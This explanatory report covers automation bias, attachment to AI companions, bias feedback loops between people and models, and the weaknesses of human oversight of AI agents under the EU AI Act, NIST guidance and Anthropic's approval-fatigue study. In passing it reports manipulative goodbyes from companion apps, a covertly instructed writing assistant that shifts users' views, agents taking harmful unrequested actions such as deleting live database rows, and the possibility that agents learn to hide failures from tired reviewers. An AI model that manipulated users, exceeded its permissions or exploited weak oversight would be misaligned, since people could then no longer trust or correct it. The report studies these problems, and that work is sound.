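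Because the appeal of a warm model fades, a developer who collects ratings after single conversations will overestimate how much people will enjoy the model a month later. Training on those ratings can therefore favor warmth for much the same reason that it favors sycophancy. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

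The longest study followed users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged reported lower well-being, and the statistical link ran mainly through spending less time with people in person. This link was small. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The study measured time with people only in the second survey, along with the later well-being scores, so the figures would look the same if unhappy people withdrew from their friends and then turned to a chatbot.

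A smaller randomized trial gives some reason to doubt that companions are especially addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes the trial, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. Commercial apps may be harder to leave than the ones researchers assign. The same paper describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps answered users' goodbyes with manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, which kept people engaged longer.

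### The Gallup survey

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must have had human friends too. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

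Gallup's researchers say that they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains the link. A made-up example shows how large a gap could appear even if AI had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and lonely people are about twice as likely to try a companion:

| | Uses an AI companion | Does not |
|---|---|---|
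| Lonely | 150 | 150 |
| Not lonely | 182 | 518 |

In this example, 33% use a companion, as in the survey. Of those users, 45% are lonely, compared with 22% of the others, although the companions made nobody lonelier. The gap could remain even if the companions had helped a few people. A third factor, such as having no adult to confide in, could also make a teenager both lonelier and more interested in a chatbot.

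### Reported benefits and the states' allegations

Many users say AI companions help them. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional interactions with AI, and a third of those consider the AI a friend. Many said it gave them comfort, confidence, motivation and good advice. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a report on young people in the UK, adds that companions are cheap, always available and non-judgmental, which matters most to people who would otherwise have no support.

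The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks. However, its participants represented UK adults in general, most of whom were presumably not looking for a companion, so the average result could hide a benefit limited to isolated people. On the other hand, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study that linked intensive use to lower well-being, particularly among people who lacked support offline. A trial that recruited only isolated people, and gave some of them no chatbot, would better test whether chatbot companionship helps them.

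On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abusing that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. The suits also allege that ChatGPT fosters dangerous emotional dependencies, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety and mental health* (2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

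These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. Proven cases would not establish how common the harm is, as with the invented citations in court. Nor do satisfied users in a survey establish that the product is safe for a teenager in crisis.

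### Whether attachment is a kind of automation bias

The states' complaint combines misplaced trust and emotional attachment, which can occur separately. Someone who follows dangerous medical advice has misjudged the evidence for it. But a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may know that it is software, never ask it for facts, and still miss it if the company shut it down. By the standard of Jovchevski and colleagues, this isn't automation bias, because he hasn't accepted any claim that evidence could contradict. If he is worse off, it may be because he has stopped seeing his friends.

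Some attachments involve a mistake, such as believing a chatbot's stories about its childhood. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who thought the chatbot shared their emotions tended to be more dependent on it. But people can also see a companion's faults and keep using it. More than a third of the users in the Elon survey said their AI agreed with them too much, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center.

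Attachment could still lead to automation bias, because people ask their companions for practical advice. In the same survey, 67% had used them for advice on health and lifestyle and 41% on finances, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. Users may be reluctant to check advice from a companion they trust as a friend. The increase in reported reliance in Kirk's trial fits this idea, but the trial also counted acting on good advice as reliance, so it doesn't show that attached users accept more errors.

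A planted-error study could test this by giving people the same wrong advice from a companion they had used for a month and from an unfamiliar chatbot. It would not detect the harm to the widower, because he might catch every error. To detect that harm, researchers would have to ask how often he sees other people and how he copes when the service is down.

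## How errors pass from people to models and back

A mistake can spread beyond the person who makes it if a developer trains a model on it. Suppose doctors at a hospital tend to blame older patients' dizziness on age. A model that learns from their notes will tend to do the same. Other doctors read its summaries and start to blame age more often. The hospital then trains the next version on their notes, or on their corrections and ratings of the summaries. The hospital might also paste a summary it likes into the system prompt as an example, which would pass on the bias without any training.

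The bias may shrink or grow at each step. It enters the model through copied text and preference training, but whether it lasts depends on how strongly the model affects its users and how much of their work is used to train the next model.

### A bias that grew from 3 points to 15

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a small bias from people to a model and on to other people. They showed 50 participants groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

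Next, 50 new people judged groups of faces and saw the model's answer after giving their own. Over 300 trials, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from about 51% to 61%. They gave these answers before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it. In a parallel chain with people in place of the model, the last participants' answers hardly changed.

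The model's answers and the "AI" label both contributed to the rise in "more sad" answers. When the researchers presented the model as another person, the share of these answers rose only to 55%. Human answers presented as an AI's had about the same effect.

The model amplified the bias because its training answers were noisy: people had judged only 63% of the groups correctly. When a model can't predict an answer from the picture, its best guess is whichever answer is more common. Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation by training the model on other sets of labels with the same 3-point bias:

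| Training labels | Labels that are correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with a slight lean toward "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with a slight lean toward "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The model trained on random labels answered "more sad" every time. This matched its training labels 53% of the time, which was the best any strategy could have done.

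### When a bias grows and when it dies out

Multiplying two numbers gives a rough estimate of how much the bias would change each round if the loop continued: how many times larger the bias is in the model than in its training data, and the share of the model's bias that its users adopt. In the faces experiment, the model's bias was about 5 times that of its training data, and people adopted about 40% of it on average, so the bias would double each round. With accurate labels, the model would not amplify the bias, which would shrink to 40% of its size each round.

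| Bias in people's answers | Noisy labels (5 × 0.4 = 2) | Accurate labels (1 × 0.4 = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 points | 3 points |
| After round 1 | 6 | 1.2 |
| After round 2 | 12 | 0.5 |
| After round 3 | 24 | 0.2 |

A bias grows when the product is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. The table assumes that each model learns only from people who used the previous one. If these people supplied a quarter of the labels and unbiased people supplied the rest, the factor of 2 would fall to 0.5, and the bias would die out even with noisy labels. But people may also bring their own bias to every round. If they added 3 points each time, the bias in the right-hand column would settle at 5 points instead of disappearing.

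These numbers are only an illustration, because Glickman and Sharot never trained a second model on the new answers. The bias also couldn't keep growing at the same rate, since it can't exceed 50 points in this task.

People can also become more accurate by working with an accurate model. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, again in answers they gave before seeing the algorithm's. A biased algorithm affected them just as much, but they believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

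### Biases that remain after the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep an AI system's bias after they stop using the system. Participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether an image contained more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most images but was always wrong about one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark. People could easily judge these images without help.

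| Share of the 40%-dark images misjudged | With AI advice | After the AI was gone | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 5–6% |
| Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% |

The bias also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which the AI had never given advice. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 out of 5 such images in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for people who had not used it.

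Practicing the task without AI first didn't protect people from the AI's errors. In the third experiment, participants who began without AI misjudged 7% of the 40%-dark images, then 37% once they had its advice. About four in five participants in that experiment said they had spotted mistakes in the advice, so noticing the errors wasn't enough either.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people either needed time to start looking carefully again or had learned a wrong rule from the AI. The evenly split images support the second explanation, because looking carefully at them can't show which color is more common. People did the unaided task right after the aided one, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would last a week. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), by the same researchers, cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed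 their decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

### Hiring and stereotypes

The same thing can happen with social judgments. Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. They then asked people which of six faces of different races and genders was most likely to be a financial manager. After seeing the generated images for 1.5 seconds at a time, people chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

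Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied a higher-stakes decision in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read about five candidates and pick three to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, which helped hide the purpose of the study. The results below are for high-status jobs such as construction manager.

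| Simulated AI advice | Recommendations favoring white candidates | Chance that people favored white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased toward other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased toward other candidates | 0% | 9% |

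People matched the moderately biased advice almost exactly. The researchers had based its 74% figure on how three real language models ranked résumés. Even people who called the advice poor often chose differently when they had it.

The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the AI's advice without choosing a much worse one. Using the advice to break a tie is reasonable in a single case, and the discrimination becomes visible only over many cases. People might resist the advice more when the AI recommends a clearly weaker candidate. The participants were also online volunteers rather than recruiters.

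According to a survey cited in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organizations with AI hiring tools have a person review applicants before rejecting them. If a company later trains a new tool on its reviewers' choices, the old tool's preferences will appear in the training data as human decisions.

AI advice can also weaken a bias. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), 782 people looked at photos of strangers and chose character traits for them. AI suggestions that fit gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped than they had been without AI. Suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias, but people adopted them less readily. So a model may influence users less after a developer corrects its bias.

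### Writing assistants

Developers train models on published text, so a writing assistant can influence later models through what its users publish. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions on how to continue from a GPT-3-based assistant with hidden instructions to argue for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting the assistant's assigned side. They were also more likely to say afterward that they held that view.

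In early trials, the assistant dropped its position when a writer argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to make it hold its position. An ordinary assistant that tends to agree with its user would probably change fewer minds.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* later found the effect on other subjects. In two experiments with 2,582 people, users' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. The subjects included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

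People may accept a model's suggested sentence just to save time, so a post can change even if its author's opinion doesn't. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines bias in nine models that draft posts or improve ones people have written, a service LinkedIn already offers. If such a model makes many posts slightly more favorable to one side, later models will learn from the altered versions instead of the originals.

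### Labels that begin as AI suggestions

Developers also need labeled examples, and many save money by having a model suggest the labels and paying people to correct them. Automation bias can then enter the training data directly. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 online workers, who each checked ten greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers attributed each figure to an AI and asked whether it was correct, but they had written the wrong ones themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

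Half of the workers only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them. The extra work led people to accept more wrong figures but also to reject fewer right ones. Workers who had to make corrections were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes in the data more than the number.

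Some of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with more favorable views accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. This is only a correlation, so something else about these workers may explain it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

People caught some types of error far more often than others. They corrected 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could notice only by understanding the reporting rules. These rule errors are also more harmful in training data, because they follow a pattern that the next model can learn.

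Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found errors are more systematic when people correct suggested labels than when they label from scratch. They also warn against judging corrected labels by how often workers agree, because two people who accept the same wrong suggestion will agree with each other.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show that suggestions make labels worse overall. However, in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), a small experiment with 54 people, a weak form of AI assistance improved accuracy. People with a stronger form opened the list of further options in 17% of tasks, compared with 29% for the weak form, which suggests they considered fewer alternatives.

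Workers may also use a chatbot to label data without telling the developer, who then pays for human labels but receives labels generated by a model. Having several workers label the same data would not help much if they all used the same chatbot.

Wrong labels can also hide a model's errors, because developers use labels to test models as well as to train them. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people working without AI were right 60.4% of the time according to a medical dataset's original labels, but 78.4% of the time according to an independent radiologist's labels. If a model had learned the mistakes in the original labels, a test against those labels would count the same mistakes as correct answers.

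### Models that defer to other programs

Some errors pass between programs before a person sees them. An agent may run another program and use its report as evidence, much as a doctor might use a summary. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether models defer to such reports when the reports are wrong. They asked models to decide whether pieces of C or C++ code had security flaws. Each piece came in two versions, one with a real flaw and one in which programmers had fixed it.

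The models also received notes from a program that analyzes code without running it. The researchers replaced some of these notes with false ones. A false assurance described a safety check that the flawed code didn't contain, while a false alarm reported that the fixed code lacked a check it contained. The model could have disproved either by reading the code it was given. The table shows the results for one model, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat.

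| Code | Correct with true notes | Correct with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, with a false assurance | 75% | 64% |
| Fixed, with a false alarm | 67% | 79% |

The false alarm helped because the model searched for the missing check and found it. An assurance gave it much less reason to search. Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven new models. False assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them, and false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any. Assurances hardly affected some models, partly because those models labeled nearly all code as flawed regardless of the notes.

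Accepting an assurance that the code disproves resembles automation bias in people, a comparison Liu and Gao also make. The models' response to false alarms resembles it less, since pilots in simulators have shut down engines because of false fire warnings. Comparing true and false notes also doesn't show whether the models would have deferred just as much to a human reviewer. The results come from invented notes about single functions, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a full software project.

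A false assurance from the program is especially hard to catch for a person who relies on the model. The program and the model both report that the code is safe, which looks like two independent checks, but the model may only have repeated the program's result.

### Whether the whole loop has been observed

Of the separate links, the influence of biased models on people has the strongest evidence, because several research groups have found it in randomized experiments with different tasks. Glickman and Sharot also showed directly that a model can amplify a bias in people's answers. Beck and colleagues showed that AI errors remain after human review, but they didn't train a model on the resulting labels. None of these experiments followed a bias from one model through its users into a second model.

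OpenAI partly blames users' ratings for its sycophantic GPT-4o update, so the update shows part of the loop in a commercial product. But the company does not say in its account whether it later trained another model on ratings of that version.

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* gives changes in language as an example of a feedback loop and warns that similar loops can exist in policing, education and hiring. Its evidence for hiring is the résumé experiment, which covers only one step of such a loop, the effect of AI advice on human decisions.

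Two successive models may share a bias because both learned it from the same old text, so finding it in both would not prove that users had carried it from one to the other. A developer could test whether users carry bias by training two otherwise identical models, one on labels from people who had used the earlier model and one on labels from people who had not. If the model trained on the earlier model's users turned out more biased, the difference would have come through those users.

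## Human oversight in law and in practice

A person who checks a model's output can stop an error before it reaches a patient or the next model's training data. Human oversight is a person's duty and power to review, correct or stop an AI system, and many laws and company policies depend on it. It protects people from a system's mistakes only if four premises hold:

- The reviewer sees the error.
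- She has the time and knowledge to judge it.
- She is free to object.
- The organization heeds her objection.

The success rates at each step multiply. Suppose a doctor notices 70% of the errors in her hospital's summaries, judges 80% of those correctly and reports 90% of the ones she recognizes, and the hospital acts on 90% of her reports. The hospital then corrects only about 45% of the errors, even though each step succeeds at least 70% of the time.

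Review can also add errors. If 50 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, the hospital in this example corrects about 23 of them. If the doctor also introduces errors into 2% of the 950 correct summaries, she adds 19 wrong ones, and the total falls only from 50 to about 46. Her review may still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are more dangerous than the ones she adds.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

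Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants, and systems that act as safety components of regulated products. A coding assistant or a tool that summarizes patients' records might fall outside both groups.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of late July 2026. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also help overseers keep in mind that people tend to trust a system's output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

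A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not cover law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Those fields probably include many of the most likely users.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties would have applied from August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a postponement, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2028, to those built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

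Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found little in the law's drafting history to explain why. They also argue that the Act gives the duty to address this bias to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. The provider must make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, which controls the reviewers' workload, training and surroundings. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence but does not explicitly require them to do anything about automation bias.

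Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to try to meet the duty in Article 14 by adding a paragraph to the manual explaining that people tend to over-rely on machines. Skitka's flight simulator study gives good reason to doubt that such a notice would work, since simply instructing participants to verify directives made no significant difference. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 should be read as requiring measures that make automation bias less likely, and they want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on the bias.

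A provider could also display so many warnings about possible errors in the system's output that reviewers start rejecting correct results. This would harm the deployer and the people whose applications reviewers wrongly refuse. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may allow this harm to keep decisions under human control.

Enforcement is difficult because one bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. A deployer could partly address this by planting errors in cases where it knows the right answer.

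### What NIST suggests and what it cannot yet measure

NIST's Generative AI Profile is voluntary. It lists suggested actions and tags each with the risks it addresses. More than 50 of them have the tag for human-AI configuration, and the table lists some of these alongside Article 14.

| Premise | Article 14 | NIST's suggested actions |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the error | Enable overseers to detect anomalies and stay aware of automation bias | Track the results of human-AI configurations and use them to make improvements |
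| She has time and knowledge | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Test the user instructions on users; check that the people who monitor reported problems can evaluate the system |
| She is free to object | Enable overseers to disregard or override the output | Give users a way to send feedback and seek redress |
| The organization heeds her | Provide a stop button or similar procedure | Escalate reported problems promptly |

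Neither document sets a minimum time for a review or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

Other NIST actions cover matters that Article 14 leaves out. NIST recommends listing oversight roles in an organization's inventory of AI systems and testing people's proficiency separately from the model's capabilities. It also suggests recording where an interface uses human images or mentions feelings, and considering users' emotional attachment before retiring a system. One of the most useful actions, recording when people override the system, is tagged only for information integrity, so a hospital that worked through only the actions tagged for human-AI configuration would miss it.

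Tracking the results of a human-AI configuration is harder than recommending one. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, sorted the results into six kinds of monitoring. Human factors, meaning how people and the system interact, had the most problems, with five gaps in knowledge and one practical barrier. It also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected it.

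Organizations often don't know who is using a system, what those people want from it, or how using it changes their behavior over time. They make too little use of the usage data they already collect and know too little about how people and systems influence each other. The burden of asking users for feedback makes these gaps hard to close in practice. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. If so, a hospital would hear from doctors who distrust the summaries and seldom from those who accept them too readily.

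### People approving a coding agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether people reviewing an AI agent's actions see the dangerous ones. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before many kinds of action, such as running a command that could delete files.

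A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check caught far more of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

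This decline is evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since about five out of six dangerous commands got through even early on. Regular breaks might restore the early rate, but most dangerous commands would still get through. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random moment. If it did not, the testers who saw it after 50 requests may have differed from the rest, for example by clicking through requests faster.

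In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9% of them. The approval rate is worrying only when combined with the planted commands. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a developer who handled 100 requests a day would meet a dangerous one about every ten days. If she caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests, she would approve one about every 12 days.

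Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, and users see it before the work starts, when changing course is easy. The rejection rate shows that the same users who approve commands with little scrutiny will often object when the question concerns their own goals. It doesn't measure the share of bad plans they catch, because people may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

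Many users have also reduced the number of permission requests they see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Of these users, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as permission to run any Python program. An agent with that permission can write and run a program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions also started in a mode that skips permission requests. A company that counts on its developers to approve each action may therefore have fewer approvals than it thinks.

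The study has limits that could bias the result either way. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command and perhaps less idea of what was normal. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the published results don't measure under-reliance. The company was also justifying an upcoming product change, under which it would stop asking most individual users for approval by default.

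Some evidence from real projects is consistent with this. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. A model graded the sessions, and the figure is not the rate for all sessions because the safety systems had selected these as suspicious.

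### Too many actions to judge

A reviewer who sees an action still has to judge whether it is safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions a reviewer can hold. A reviewer in the loop approves each decision, one on the loop watches and steps in when something goes wrong, and one over the loop sets the goals and reviews overall performance. The book calls it "impossible by construction" to approve each action of a long-running agent.

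If an agent takes 300 actions in an hour, a developer who does nothing but review them has 12 seconds for each. Some actions need no thought, but to judge whether a deletion is safe, she may have to know what the file contains, which other programs use it and what the agent did 40 steps earlier. At two minutes per action, she would need ten hours to review that hour of work.

Adding reviewers costs money, and many organizations lack qualified people. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned both problems and said it is hard to keep human checks going while a product gains users quickly. Research offers limited help so far because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most studies of oversight concern conventional AI, which typically produces a single prediction or score for a person to assess.

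### Whether anyone may object, and who listens

The experiments on reliance can't show whether reviewers feel free to object at work, because laboratory volunteers have no quota to meet or manager to disappoint. If a hospital expects a doctor to see 30 patients before lunch, every summary she questions makes her late. An "override" button lets her object, but it doesn't give her the time to do so or protect her from a complaint about her pace.

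Someone who oversees her own agent faces a milder version of the same conflict, even without pressure from her employer, because each refusal delays work she wants finished.

An objection can also come too late or lead to no action. A stop button prevents an agent's next action but does not restore a file it has already deleted. One participant in the NIST workshops was unsure what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Another did not know where to report bad behavior by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. A doctor who does not know where to report a faulty summary might correct the patient's chart and tell nobody, leaving the same fault in all the other summaries.

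An organization can investigate both premises with records it probably has. It can measure how often reviewers object, how often a manager reverses them and how long a correction takes. If the reviewers with the heaviest workloads rarely object and the others often do, workload is a likelier explanation for the difference than the quality of the AI.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies cause harm by legitimizing faulty or controversial systems. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, without having to show that the algorithm is good enough to use.

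Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence. Under the same rule, a hospital could not rely on doctors' review of summaries until it had tested how many errors the doctors catch.

This criticism applies less to Article 14 than to a policy that relies on a reviewer alone, because the Act presents oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. Still, a provider could comply with much of Article 14 by supplying the right controls and instructions, even if no one had shown that overseers could use them to catch errors.

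Madeleine Clare Elish's objection is about who gets blamed after an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest person, takes the blame even if she had little control, which protects the technology and the institution behind it. If a doctor has ten seconds to approve a summary and misses the penicillin allergy, an inquiry may conclude that she failed to check the record and never examine who set the time limit.

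Blaming a person for an AI error is fair only if they had a realistic chance to prevent the harm, and some people do. A lawyer who files invented citations could usually have caught them with a quick search, so holding him responsible is fair and may make others more careful. Blame can also fall on an organization rather than an individual. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot.

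### The argument that agents weaken their overseers

Green and Elish wrote before people used AI agents widely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of these agents makes oversight worse than it needs to be. An agent's user has to pursue her own task while granting permissions, checking results and foreseeing consequences. The agent produces its reasoning, plans and tool calls faster than she can read them, and in a form better suited to the software than to her.

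They argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". The more work an agent does, the less its user practices the skills needed to catch its mistakes. This extends Bainbridge's warning about automated plants to software agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers take shortcuts such as trusting that an agent will follow its stated plan, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

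Training could make this worse. If a developer counts approvals as success, an agent may learn to write confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. It might also learn which failures its users tend to overlook, and hide them. Errors would then again pass from people to models, but Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop only as a possibility and haven't shown it happening in a product.

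The evidence for the rest of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is uneven. The falling rate of refusals in Anthropic's study supports their claim about fatigue within a session, but it can't show a lasting loss of skill. For that claim, they draw on users' own accounts, research on other kinds of automation and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as they happen. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that users seldom read explanations closely and can be misled by wrong ones. A third is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues think this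 relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and point out that training on users' preferences would depend on the same tired users.

Yet weaker oversight does not always lead to more harm, because the agent may also make fewer mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 10 dangerous mistakes in 1,000 actions and its user catches half of them, so 5 get through. A better agent makes only one in 1,000 actions, but its user has grown inattentive and catches 14% of such mistakes, so an average of 0.86 get through. The second case would be more harmful mainly if the remaining mistakes were much more serious, or if the agent failed in a new way and the user no longer knew how to take over.

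### Forms of review that suit people

The case for keeping human review is strongest where the reviewer knows something the system doesn't. A doctor, for example, can ask a patient whether she has ever reacted to penicillin. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI do best together when the people are better at the task than the AI, which also supports using reviewers selectively. Testing before release can't replace judgment during use because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take.

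Review also gives people affected by a decision someone to appeal to. An applicant who challenges a refused loan tells the reviewer which case to look at and often what is wrong with it, such as a misread income. This makes the error much easier to see than it would be among hundreds of routine approvals. Appeals don't help people who never learn that a system made a mistake about them.

The evidence favors having agents ask for approval less often and about larger pieces of work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once, so that the reviewer can judge how they fit together. They also recommend setting limits in advance on what an agent may do without permission. These limits matter even when people review plans carefully, because an agent can depart from a plan its user has approved. Irreversible actions need approval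 beforehand, since a later review can't undo them. Despite its own results, Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

A second reviewer helps if they work independently and are reasonably good at the task. Two people who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if their misses were unrelated, while two who each catch 13.6% would catch only about 25%. Skitka's pairs, who worked side by side, did no better than people working alone. The Act's requirement that two people separately confirm a biometric match is therefore sensible, provided the second doesn't see the first one's answer.

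Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers should not benefit from approving output or have to meet approval targets. They also propose breaks, shifts and task rotation to limit fatigue, and regular work without AI to maintain the skills that review requires. These proposals come from research on other kinds of work, and their effect on the oversight of agents is largely untested. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest changes to the interface, such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's.

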